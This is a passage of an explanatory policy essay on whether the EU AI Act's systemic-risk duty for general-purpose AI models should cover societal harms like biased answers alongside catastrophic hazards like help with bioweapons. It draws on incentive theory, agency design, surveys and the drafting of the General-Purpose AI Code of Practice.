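# Should one systemic-risk duty for general-purpose AI models cover both societal harms and catastrophic hazards?

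## The question and the EU rules that raise it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It requires the companies behind the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These include threats to fundamental rights and democracy as well as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether one duty should cover all of these risks or whether the different harms need separate rules.

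### Two harms from one model

Suppose that one model has two faults. When a user with some training in biology asks about a pathogen, it gives them steps towards a weapon that they could not have worked out alone. It also gives systematically worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect, misreading their questions more often and offering less detailed advice.

The weapon could kill large numbers of people who have never used the model, and it takes only one user with bad intentions. An attack may never happen, and there is almost nothing to observe beforehand. Afterwards the damage is obvious and irreversible, even if investigators struggle to establish what the model contributed.

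The dialect fault hurts the model's own users every day. A single poor answer rarely matters much, but over millions of conversations one group gets worse help with job applications, medical questions and official forms. Hardly anyone notices, because each user sees only their own answers and the gap shows up only when somebody compares answers across groups. The company can fix the fault by retraining the model, but some of the consequences, such as a missed diagnosis, may be irreversible.

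Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They separate risks that come from a model's capabilities from risks that come from its reach, meaning the number of people who use it directly. The reach risks are mostly effects of bias. They argue that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so its harms are probably less severe, but that people already use these models so widely that the harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". They see no consensus about the probability or exact severity of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and cyber threats. The study reasons about how harm would arise and does not measure how much has occurred. Its most useful point for regulation is that bias appears in ordinary use, while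 dangerous capabilities matter mostly when somebody intends harm, so detecting them takes different tests. For example, testing whether a model helps with pathogens does not show how it treats dialects.

The dialect fault is a societal harm, meaning a harm to fundamental rights, equality, privacy, public discourse or democracy, usually spread over many people and many uses. Help with a pathogen is a catastrophic hazard, meaning a possible source of sudden mass harm. The other main catastrophic hazards are large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The AI Act uses neither label, and some risks fit both. For example, a cyberattack on a hospital network can endanger lives and expose patients' records.

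### Models and systems

The Act regulates AI models separately from the AI systems that companies build on them. Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of applications. A system is what a person uses. Röttger and colleagues give a particular version of GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

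The distinction matters more for the dialect fault than for the pathogen. Dangerous biological knowledge is present wherever the model is used. The dialect fault also starts in the model, but the harm it does depends on the system around it. It does little harm in a recipe app but much more in a tool that screens job applicants, and the model's provider may not know which products other companies have built with the model.

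The Act has further rules for some of those products, which it classes as "high-risk" AI systems and which include hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, delayed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Discrimination and data-protection law applies to such tools in the meantime, but protection under the AI Act now depends more on the duty on model providers than its drafters planned.

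The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. But the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Systemic risk" is a term from financial regulation, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than one part. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it through the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. The financial definitions focus on how institutions interact, while the AI Act's definition, in Article 3(65), starts from the capabilities of a class of models.

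Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In principle, a mild harm that happens constantly and a severe one that is unlikely can therefore both count as serious risks.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. On a strict reading, the definition excludes harms that weaker models cause just as easily. Whether that reading is right became the central legal dispute over the Code of Practice, which fills in the details of the duty.

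The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact may come from the models' reach or from negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a regulator can act on harm that is already happening and on harm it can predict. These effects may concern "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", a list that puts fundamental rights on the same footing as public security.

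Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain includes the company that trains a model, the companies that build products on it, and the people who use those products. A fault in the model can affect every one of those products at once.

Neither hypothetical harm fits all of these criteria perfectly. Help with a pathogen is a matter of public health and security, and it is specific to advanced capabilities if weaker models cannot provide it. It fits the propagation test slightly awkwardly, since one user of one product would be enough to cause the harm. The dialect fault meets the propagation test easily, and it touches the right to equal treatment. But it is hard to call the fault specific to advanced capabilities because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, any reasonably capable language model can be biased.

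### Which models the duty covers

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model can qualify as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in two ways. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus left both unchanged.

A model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also raise or lower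 the threshold as technology changes.

Training compute is convenient because a company can count it before release, but it is only a rough guide to danger and an even rougher one to social impact. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold may miss smaller AI systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while covering large models that few institutions rely on.

The other route is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must find, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of what it can consider. Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000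 registered business users in the EU.

A model's users are hard to count. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with the model directly, since almost every internet user now encounters AI-written text somewhere. But when a customer builds an app on a model through a programming interface, the company offering that access may see one customer rather than the app's thousands of users. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every sufficiently large host of a model, including those that offer other companies' models, report monthly user numbers for the regulator to add up. They leave open whether the Act allows such a requirement.

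A provider whose model the Commission designates because of its reach has the same obligations as one whose model crossed the compute threshold. Oddly, a model can come under the duty because very many people use it, yet the definition of the risks its provider must assess still refers to high-impact capabilities.

### What providers must do

Article 55(1), in application since 2 August 2025, sets four obligations for these providers:

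- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
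- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The obligation to assess and mitigate risks is the core of the systemic-risk duty, but it does not specify which risks come first or how much effort each deserves. Of the other three obligations, cybersecurity mainly guards against theft or tampering, which matters most for a model with dangerous capabilities, and adversarial testing suits deliberate misuse better than the slow effects of ordinary use. Incident reporting is more mixed. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which is worded for AI systems rather than models, includes deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but also breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

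The examples of systemic risk are in Recital 110, again in the European Commission's edition. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but have no binding force of their own. Recital 110 begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, then turns to democratic processes and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then lists concerns from international work on AI, including lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence continues with harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy, and ends with chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

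The recital's list is open-ended and unranked. The recital also states that systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. This is good evidence that the legislators had both kinds of harm in mind, but it does not help a provider divide a testing budget between them.

### What a code of practice can settle

The Act leaves much of that detail to codes of practice. The relevant one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it.

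Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting such codes written. The office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". A code should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out measures that are proportionate to those risks and take account of their severity and probability. The Act therefore gives the drafters some room to treat risks differently.

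A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gets a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

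The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, slightly reduced the Code's standing. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, explaining that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations, taking utmost account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission can lay down common rules instead. Despite the amendment, Articles 53 and 55 in the Commission's consolidated text still refer to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice".

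The Code therefore cannot change the definition of systemic risk or release anyone from Article 55. Its list of risks still matters a great deal in practice. A provider that follows a code the Commission has judged adequate can point to its compliance when the AI Office asks what it has done, and it has less reason to spend money on harms that the Code treats as optional.

The EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, has its own systemic-risk duty for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues summarise it as requiring these companies to deal with illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, risks to civic discourse and elections, and harms to minors and public well-being.

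### Three ways to arrange the duty

Röttger and colleagues think the AI Act could plausibly focus on risks from a model's capabilities, risks from its reach, or both.

If a single duty treated both kinds of risk equally, a provider would have to look for dialect bias in its model as seriously as it checks whether the model could help someone work with dangerous pathogens. It would also have to justify leaving either risk out of its assessment. The legal obligation would be the same for both, though the tests would differ. Article 55 of the AI Act, read on its own, is closest to this arrangement.

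One duty with a priority list would keep a single law and a single regulator. Every provider would have to assess the risks named on the list, and would decide for each model whether other risks needed the same assessment. Article 56's requirement to consider severity and probability gives this approach some support. Its effect would depend largely on who writes the list and what a provider must do about harms missing from it.

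Separate regimes would place the two kinds of harm under different laws, duties or regulators. A law on catastrophic hazards could require tests before release and strict secrecy about the results. The dialect fault could come under discrimination or consumer law, or under a new duty that relies on data from actual use. Separate regimes protect people from both kinds of harm only if both halves become law and are enforced. A single duty has a similar weakness if its priority list leaves societal harms entirely to the provider's discretion. Speakers of the dialect may then be no better off than under a law that covers only catastrophic hazards.

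## Arguments for one duty and for separate duties

The main argument for separate duties is that providers and regulators have limited staff, so work on one kind of harm may come at the expense of the other. The main argument for a single duty is that two laws may leave some harms uncovered and make companies do the same work twice.

### Dilution and crowding out

The dilution argument is that each harm the law adds to a mandatory list takes up some of the limited time and expertise available for testing models. Few people can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and the period for testing before release is short. Errors about catastrophic hazards also tend to be worse, because nobody can undo an epidemic. If all of this is true, a long list leaves the public less safe, even when every harm on it is real.

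The best reply is that the total amount of effort is not fixed, because a law can make a company hire more people. Those who study discrimination in language models would not otherwise work on virology, so adding bias to the list of risks need not take anybody away from pathogens. The reply is weaker for resources that both kinds of work share, such as the weeks between training and release, the attention of senior managers and the staff of the AI Office. Providers can hire evaluators more easily than they can find more time, so dilution is probably most serious just before a release.

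The reverse fear is that a duty written around catastrophe would crowd out work on societal harms. Companies would hire people who can test for catastrophic hazards, the regulator would learn to judge those tests, and both would get worse at noticing anything else. Societal harms are already happening, so the neglect would hurt people immediately. On this view, a narrow duty can leave the dialect speakers worse off than no duty at all, because it draws away people who might have worked on their problem.

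A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair answer to a demand for silence about catastrophe, but it is less help to a regulator that must divide a small staff's time between the two.

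*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the complaint that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) distracts from harms that AI causes today. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which in turn distract from those harms. The first step is open to doubt because the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and may have caused the worry about extinction as well. The second is open to doubt because more investment need not mean less work on present harms. The paper considers a related complaint stronger, that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from such harms.

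These objections are strong against a claim about public debate but weaker against a claim about law, because law affects what companies do much more directly. A legislator lists certain tests, and companies run the tests on the list.

### Effort moves to what is easier to measure

One economic model can produce either of two seemingly opposite predictions, dilution and crowding out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some better than others. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what the test covers.

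In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost, C, that depends on all of it. The employer receives a benefit, B, but sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a bonus on those signals. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra bonus equals the extra cost. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and that the worker does some of both. The best bonus rate for task 1 is then:

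α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what slightly more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement, so a more cautious worker or a less reliable test makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller.

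The important term is C₁₂, which measures how work on one task changes the difficulty of working on the other. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and an hour on test preparation makes an hour on creative writing harder. The numerator then shrinks, and the best bonus may be zero or negative if the unmeasured task matters enough. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and rewarding the measurable task also encourages work on the other. An employer therefore cannot set a sensible reward for one task without knowing what else the worker has to do.

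Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder has to divide effort between these tasks and the unmeasured work is essential, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. So the owner does best to pay a fixed price. This assumes the builder will do some decent work without a bonus.

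For the systemic-risk duty, the AI Office corresponds to the employer in the model, and the provider corresponds to the worker. The office pays no bonuses, but a provider gains when the office accepts its assessment without further questions.

Suppose a provider has 100 evaluator-days before a release to divide between catastrophic hazards and societal harms. Suppose also that protection against each grows with the square root of the days spent on it, because evaluators find the most obvious problems first. If the public values both kinds of protection equally, the best division is 50 days each. But the provider wants credit from the regulator, and the credit for each kind of work is the protection it gives multiplied by how visible that protection is to an inspector. If one kind is twice as visible as the other, the provider earns the most credit by spending 80 days on the more visible kind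 and 20 on the other.

| What the inspector can check more easily | Days on catastrophic hazards | Days on societal harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | Best division |
| Catastrophic hazards | 80 | 20 | Crowding out |
| Societal harms | 20 | 80 | Dilution |

In both lopsided cases, protection against the neglected harm falls by about 37%. The provider puts its effort where the work is visible, even though it has no preference between the two harms and does not want to deceive anyone.

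Whether a single duty would crowd out work on societal harms or dilute work on catastrophic hazards depends on what an inspector can check. A test of help with pathogens can produce a score, which the inspector compares with a threshold everyone agreed on beforehand. Damage to public debate produces no such score, which suggests crowding out. Yet bias tests are often cheap and quick, and users complain about bad answers, whereas the only visible result of good work on catastrophic hazards is that no attack happens. This suggests dilution. A duty enforced mainly through documents written before release probably favours work on catastrophic hazards, while public pressure after release probably favours work on societal harms.

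Separate duties would stop the shift by reserving 50 days for each kind of harm, but they could waste work. Suppose that any assessment needs 30 days of preparation to arrange access to the model, build testing tools and document the version, and that one team could do this once for both kinds of harm. Under a single duty, 70 of the 100 days remain for testing, and an 80 to 20 split leaves 14 of them for the neglected harm. Under two duties that repeat the preparation, each kind of harm gets 20 days of testing, which is six more for the neglected harm and 36 fewer for the favoured one. If the preparation takes more than 37.5 days, even the neglected harm gets more testing under the single duty.

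A single duty with a guaranteed minimum of 35 days for each category of risk would do better than either alternative. But an inspector would then have to distinguish 35 days of serious work from 35 days of form-filling, so compliance would again be hard to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer dividing tasks among workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and attach strong incentives only to the first job. This supports separate teams with different kinds of supervision, but it gives less support to separate laws, since one law could require both teams. The evidence they cite comes from businesses such as electronics sales and fast food, and their theory leaves out the customers, investors and courts that a provider also answers to.

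### Regulators with several goals

The AI Office has a version of the same problem, because it answers to politicians who want several things from it. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applies the multitask model to US government agencies. He argues that an agency will neglect hard-to-measure goals when they conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if industry has not captured the agency and its staff sincerely want what the legislature wants.

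The Forest Service is Biber's main example. A 1960 law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife and fish. Timber is easy to count, unlike rare animals. For years the service still focused heavily on timber, partly because it was slow to collect information about anything else. It gave the other goals more weight in the late 1980s and 1990s, as it hired people from a wider range of professions.

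Measurement was only part of the cause. Biber acknowledges that members of Congress from timber regions pressed for more logging, and that a significant part of the service's budget came from timber sales. The agency may to some extent have been doing what Congress wanted. The case shows that an agency with a broad legal mandate can pursue it narrowly for decades, but not how much the mandate's breadth contributed to this.

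One remedy is to split the agency, as Congress did in 1974 when it divided the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and placing research and development elsewhere. Biber thinks such splits can help, especially when a hard-to-measure goal needs its own agency, but that their use is limited because many goals concern the same thing. For example, separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation in one forest would need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would again have several goals.

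A general-purpose model is more like the forest than the nuclear programme. Retraining it to fix the dialect fault might change how it responds to questions about pathogens. Stricter filtering of biology questions might block ordinary medical questions, perhaps more often in some dialects than in others. So two regulators could each order a sensible change that undoes the other's work.

The nuclear example also involves a different kind of conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote an industry as well as police it. So did Japan's nuclear safety agency, one of three cases in Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*, according to a Cato Institute review. Promoting an industry conflicts with policing it more than two kinds of protection conflict with each other, so such failures are weak evidence against a single systemic-risk duty.

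Biber describes remedies that fall between relying on one agency and dividing the work between two. A second agency can comment on the first one's decisions, or have the power to block them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project might drive a species to extinction. An EU equivalent would leave the AI Office in charge but let an equality or data-protection authority challenge what the Office accepts. Giving the second agency more power would better protect the goal the first one neglects, but would probably cause more delay and litigation.

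Paperwork can also have indirect effects. Since 1970, US agencies have had to study the environmental impact of their major projects, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber finds the evidence on results ambiguous. He suggests that the most important effect may have come from the biologists and other specialists agencies hired to write the documents, although some agencies kept them out of real decisions. A mandatory assessment of societal harms might likewise have more effect through the people a provider has to employ than through the report itself.

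### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

Crowding out could also begin with voters. If stories about extinction make people indifferent to biased hiring tools, legislators have less reason to act on bias. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such stories have this effect on people, using three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 people in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

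Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

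As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the larger third study gave only weak support for this.

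One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third study, the effect was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the groups in that study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

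This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make the public stop caring about bias, but we can infer little from it about companies or regulators. Participants could give every risk a high score, whereas a provider has to divide its evaluators' time between risks. Participants also read five headlines once, while institutions form their priorities over years, through hiring, grants and repeated meetings with the same experts.

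*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a later overview of research, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention unresolved. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. Because the AI Act operates through institutions, the unresolved institutional effects matter most for the design of the duty.

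### Different experts, different thresholds

Another argument for separate duties is that the two kinds of risk require different expertise to assess. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens takes biologists, secure facilities and secrecy about the results. Finding the dialect fault takes linguists, data from actual use and, ideally, publication, so that outsiders can compare models. If a single duty leads to a single template, the template will probably suit one of these jobs badly. On this view, it would be better to give each job to people who know how to do it.

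Supporters of a single legal duty can reply that it does not require a single method. Article 55 requires assessment and mitigation, and a provider can comply with two teams that work almost independently. The argument for separate duties is more persuasive when applied to supervisors. An official who can handle dangerous biological information is unlikely to be the right person to judge a study of dialects, and a small office may not be able to afford both kinds of expert.

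A harder problem is that release thresholds suit rare disasters better than they suit bias. Many proposals for dealing with catastrophic hazards use risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk, usually defined by capability, that determine whether a company may release a model. If tests show that a model lets an untrained person complete the difficult steps towards a weapon, for example, the company holds it back. Bias has no obvious threshold. Every language model has some bias, so a threshold of zero would stop every release, and any higher threshold might seem to permit the discrimination below it. A duty built around release decisions will therefore tend to leave out harms that never justify stopping a release on their own.

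A legislator can keep a single duty and use thresholds only where they fit. For bias, the duty could require providers to measure results across groups regularly, correct large gaps by a deadline, and publicly explain any that remain. The rules for societal harms and those for catastrophic hazards would then have little in common except the duty's name and the regulator.

Hacker and colleagues object to another threshold, the one in the legal definition. They argue that the AI Act conflates which risks are systemic with which companies must deal with them. They propose recognising a risk as systemic even when less advanced models also cause it, then limiting the duty openly on practical grounds, such as training compute, measured capability or company size. Small companies could still be exempt, without the law treating large-scale discrimination as less systemic because older models also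 cause it.

### Whether the same safeguards work for both

If the same safeguards reduce both kinds of harm, separate duties would make companies pay for those safeguards twice. Both kinds of harm arise because companies train models they do not fully understand, release them to millions of people and learn about many faults afterwards. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether the same safeguards work for both.

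Uuk and colleagues invited 303 specialists and received complete answers from 76. Each rated whether 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four groups of risk taken from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety; and harmful bias and discrimination. For the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, the share of experts who agreed varied across the four risks as follows.

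| Measure | Lowest agreement for any risk | Highest agreement for any risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audit before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
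| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

All eight measures had majority support for every risk. Support for filtering varied most across risks. Support for whistleblower protection varied least, which makes sense because an employee can report any kind of wrongdoing through the same channel. Thresholds had only a bare majority for at least one risk, which fits the worry that they suit some harms better than others.

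The experts' written comments distinguish between the two kinds of risk more than the percentages do. Respondents thought safety drills, in which a company rehearses an emergency, suited acute risks but not slow ones such as bias or damage to democracy. They doubted that companies could make a model "unlearn" a bias, because knowledge inside a model is interconnected. Some warned that outside auditors might miss bias and slowly developing risks. However, only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility.

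There are reasons to discount the headline agreement. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the law demanded every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator checked their work. These assumptions remove the scarcity that the dilution argument is about. Participants also did not weigh costs. "Risk assessment before release" is a category of measures, so experts can agree that it would reduce both CBRN risk and bias while imagining entirely different tests. In the worked example, the survey suggests that some preparation is shared, but it does not show whether this takes five days or 50.

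The choice of measures and experts may also have biased the results. Of the respondents, 38% specialised in AI safety and 18% in discrimination and bias, while only 8% worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues refined their list of measures after 15 people rated an earlier version at a workshop, held during a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre in California. Restrictions on deepfakes and labels for AI-generated content were among the five measures rated lowest at the workshop, and neither is in the final list of 27. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that safety measures also help with societal harms than that measures designed for societal harms help with catastrophic hazards.

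Its results support sharing some parts of the duty more than others. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for outside auditors seem to apply to both societal harms and catastrophic hazards, while capability thresholds, drills and tests seem specific to particular harms.

### Harms that fall between two laws

Advocates of one duty also argue that a single harm can fall under more than one law. For example, a falsehood written by an AI model may spread through a platform's recommendations and disrupt an election or a hospital. If one law covers catastrophic hazards and another covers platforms, each supervisor can reasonably treat the case as the other's responsibility, whereas a single duty would make one office responsible for all of it.

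The AI Act already contains a boundary of this kind. Under Recital 118, when a very large online platform builds a model into its service, its risk management under the Digital Services Act is presumed to satisfy the AI Act too, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies examine the model and the platform together. For example, an assessment of the conversational AI in Microsoft's Bing would have to consider both how often the model makes errors and how a search engine's reach turns those errors into a public problem.

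*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes "the risk fragmentation problem", in which different groups use different terms and methods for ethical, catastrophic and existential risks, and dangers that no method covers can build up.

Legislators can deliberately make two laws overlap, though, and require the two regulators to share information. A single duty prevents gaps only if its list of risks is complete. It also creates overlaps with other laws. The dialect fault may already fall under discrimination, consumer and data-protection law, so a provider could have to assess it several times for different authorities.

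### Societal harm as a route to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's main argument challenges the division between societal harms and catastrophic hazards. She calls the usual picture of existential risk from AI "decisive", meaning a single overwhelming event, typically caused by a system far more intelligent than people. She proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a further shock causes civilisation to collapse irreversibly. If this is a real possibility, a regulator who cares only about catastrophe still has a reason to watch some societal harms.

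She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has discouraged dissent, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this has ended civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what is happening, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

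Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly the effects of COVID-19 spread from one region to economies and supply chains worldwide. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, replying that the complexity is real and is why regulators need better monitoring.

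Neither reply shows that the route is likely. The pandemic showed that shocks travel fast, but societies recovered from it. Kasirzadeh does not estimate a probability, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more modestly that present AI harms can make other existential risks worse. It also gives no quantitative estimates and describes itself as a first step. The accumulative argument is best taken as a reason not to assume that societal harms are irrelevant to catastrophe, but it is too speculative to determine how a provider should divide its testing.

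The argument also supports including some societal harms more strongly than others. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Disinformation and mass surveillance fit her account well because they weaken a society's ability to respond to a crisis. A model that gives worse answers to speakers of one dialect probably does not fit it. If the duty covered societal harms only as early stages of a catastrophe, it would exclude this fault, even though the fault is unfair to the people it affects whether or not a catastrophe follows. The case for including it has to rest on the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

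Kasirzadeh's position is closer to one framework with different duties than to a single uniform duty. For decisive risks, she recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and strict protocols, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. She would connect the central and sectoral levels.

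### Agreement without shared reasons

The last argument for one duty is that it could attract broader political support. A law needs supporters when legislators write it and again when companies ask to weaken it. If the duty covers bias as well as weapons, civil-rights groups and AI safety organisations both have a reason to defend it, and they should have more influence together than separately.

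Such a coalition may not hold. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. Hinton said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and that hers were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Allies who rank the dangers so differently may turn on each other when a negotiator offers to cover only some of them. A broad duty also attracts more opponents, since a company that accepts tests for weapons risks may still fight having to assess its models' effects on democracy.

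Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that people can cooperate despite such differences through an "incompletely theorized agreement". In this idea from constitutional law, people support the same practical measure for different reasons, without resolving their deeper disagreement. For example, someone worried about extinction and someone worried about discrimination could both want companies to report incidents, without agreeing on which incidents matter most. In a summary of their paper for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas add that disagreements in AI policy do not divide neatly into "near-term" and "long-term" camps, so the division may look deeper than it is.

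Their proposal fits the measures that Uuk and colleagues' experts supported for every risk, since people can want protection for whistleblowers or access for independent auditors without sharing a theory of danger. It works less well for a priority list, because whoever decides which harms every provider must assess, and which a provider may leave out, has to give reasons for the ranking. The agreement was supposed to avoid the need for such reasons.

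## How societal harms moved to an optional list while the Code was drafted

The Code's drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The first two required every provider that signed to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In the third, discrimination became one of about a dozen examples of harms that a provider had to assess only under certain conditions.

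### Who wrote the drafts and who commented

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three divided the systemic-risk duty into risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The risk assessment group was responsible for the list of risks, as the comment form in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows.

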